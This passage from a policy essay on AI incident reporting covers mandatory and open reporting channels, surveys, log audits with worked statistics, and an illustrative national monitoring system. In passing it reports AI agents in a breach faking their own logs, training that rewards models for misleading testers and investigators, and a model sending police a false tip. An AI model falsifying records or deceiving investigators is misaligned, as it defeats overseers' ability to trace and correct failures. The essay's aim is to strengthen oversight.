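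McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they already share information about software flaws and the politics are easier. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) also concentrates on national security but would make reporting compulsory. Starting with security is practical, but the resulting database would omit harms such as the London patient's false diagnosis. Consumer Sentinel shows how much a database can reflect the interests of its main contributors. McGregor proposes labeling the data clearly as security incidents, which would at least warn readers not to treat it as a count of all AI harm.

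If several agencies receive reports, they need to agree on categories from the start. In cybersecurity, 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. Dixon and Frase propose minimum national standards that each agency could add to. Another option is a single point of contact that passes reports on, as the US Coast Guard's response centre does for oil spills and railway accidents. That would also help victims who don't know where to report.

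GovAI wants serious incidents to be independently investigated as well as reported, and so do Dixon and Frase. OpenAI's voluntary arrangement after the Hugging Face breach shows why, since the company limited which days and questions outsiders could examine. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests having an insurer jointly owned by AI companies review its members' incidents. Members would have money at stake and the expertise to understand what went wrong, but they would also share an interest in keeping embarrassing findings private. The strict conflict-of-interest standards that Matias and Zhang call for would therefore be especially important here.

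AI systems may mislead the people investigating them, a problem that fraud research barely touches. Matias and Zhang warn that some training methods reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Agents involved in the Hugging Face breach faked some of their own logs. GovAI proposes specifying which data developers must preserve and making it easier to trace an agent to its operator, but these measures would help only if the agents could not alter those records.

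Some incidents can be explained without a deep theory of AI behaviour. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) attributes the recent testing failures to faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If that is right, publishing the cause of one escape could have helped other developers check for the same fault. GovAI also wants developers to plan how to fix failures, regulators to follow up, and the whole industry to learn from them.

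Hoefer argues that governments will find AI harms easier to handle if everyone works from a shared factual record, which confidential reports cannot supply. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades national systems partly on whether officials have published records of receiving or handling specific incidents, because a reporting channel can exist in law without anyone using it.

Publishing incident reports can expose users' private details, trade secrets and ways to attack a system. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing the written account with categories broad enough that many reports fall into each. This protects people but, like the "other fraud" code in England, loses the detail that reveals a new kind of harm. A regulator could publish the categories and let approved investigators read the full accounts.

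### What to collect besides reports

Usage figures are the easiest addition. A developer already knows roughly how many people use its products, and a regulator needs that number to tell whether a system has many reported incidents because it is dangerous or because it is widely used. Companies may regard the figures as commercially sensitive, but they could give them to the regulator in confidence. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* also suggests recording each system's characteristics and whether anyone audited it before release, and using independent databases to check what companies report.

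Repeated surveys cost more. If an interview cost $50, interviewing 20,000 people a year would cost $1 million. Only a survey can estimate how many people noticed a harm and told nobody, but its wording and method must stay the same for results to be comparable from year to year.

Random audits of logs can find harms that victims missed. Suppose auditors read 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million conversations and find 20 with dangerous advice. The estimated rate is 0.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.31 per cent. If they find none, the full logs could still contain up to about 30,000 such conversations, so an audit of this size is good at measuring common harms but poor at ruling out rare ones.

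Automated screening makes an audit more efficient, but it can hide part of the problem. In one example, a filter flags one million conversations as suspicious, and auditors read 5,000 of those and 5,000 unflagged ones.

| | Total | Dangerous ones in the sample | Estimated dangerous conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 million | 500 of 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Not flagged | 99 million | 1 of 5,000 | about 20,000 |

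The estimate for unflagged conversations is based on a single case, and the true number could be anywhere from about 500 to 110,000. An auditor who read only flagged conversations would not know this. Reading more of the unflagged conversations would narrow the range most.

Audits raise a serious privacy problem, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a regulator. Auditors could read the logs on the company's premises with names removed, but a conversation can identify someone without naming them. Companies also delete some logs and never store others. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored.

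Short retention periods also limit searches for past incidents. Anthropic took about two months to notice that a model had sent police a false tip, so a log kept for only 30 days would have been deleted by then. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as making financial decisions. This would store less private data than keeping all logs longer, but it requires knowing in advance where incidents are likely.

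### An illustrative system

The following system is an illustration with invented numbers. A country has 50 million adults, of whom 20 million use AI assistants. The regulator wants to track how many people a year follow an assistant's wrong advice and lose money or fall ill. It sets up three sources of information:

1. Developers and large deployers must report serious incidents and near misses, state how many people use their systems, and search their logs when the regulator asks.
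2. Anyone can report a harm through a short public form and receive a reply.
3. Interviewers ask 20,000 randomly chosen adults each year what happened to them and whom they told.

The survey finds 200 victims in the first year and 220 in the second. Each respondent represents 2,500 adults, so the estimates are 500,000 and 550,000 victims.

| | First year | Second year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, from companies | 20 million | 25 million | 1.25 |
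| Public reports, without duplicates | 15,000 | 22,500 | 1.5 |
| Victims, from the survey | 500,000 | 550,000 | 1.1 |
| Victims per 100 users | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.88 |
| Reports per 100 victims | 3.0 | 4.1 | 1.36 |

Reports rose by half, but the survey suggests most of the rise came from more people using the assistants and more victims reporting. The regulator should treat the smaller changes with caution because, given sampling error, the number of victims could have fallen by about 10 per cent or risen by about 30 per cent. The harm per user probably fell, but it might have stayed level. The reporting rate almost certainly rose, because reports grew faster than the highest plausible increase in victims.

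Reports and logs can also be used together to investigate a single fault. Suppose 60 people report that an assistant gave the wrong dose of the same drug. The regulator asks the developer to search its logs, and the developer finds 4,000 conversations with the same error. Some users will have ignored the advice, so 4,000 is not a count of injuries, but the developer can now correct the fault and warn everyone it can still identify. The survey would probably have missed the fault because, even if each conversation involved a different person, 4,000 people are fewer than one in 10,000 adults.

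| Part | Question it answers | What stays unanswered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory channel | What failed, how often, and among how many users? | Causes, near misses that no outsider saw, and harm per user |
| Open channel | What new harms are people noticing? | Early warning of harms that companies missed or did not have to report |
| Yearly survey | How many people noticed a harm, and what share reported it? | Whether more reports mean more harm |

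If each person harmed has an independent 3 per cent chance of reporting, the open channel has a 95 per cent chance of receiving at least one report once a new fault has harmed about 100 people. Without that channel, the regulator might wait a year for a survey that could not identify the fault. If it relied on the channel alone, it would see reports rise by 50 per cent and might wrongly conclude that assistants had become more dangerous.

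A lending model that penalises applicants from certain postcodes could escape all three, because rejected applicants would not see the pattern and a lender that never checked would have nothing to report. The regulator would have to audit the lender's decisions or send in matched applications to find the pattern.
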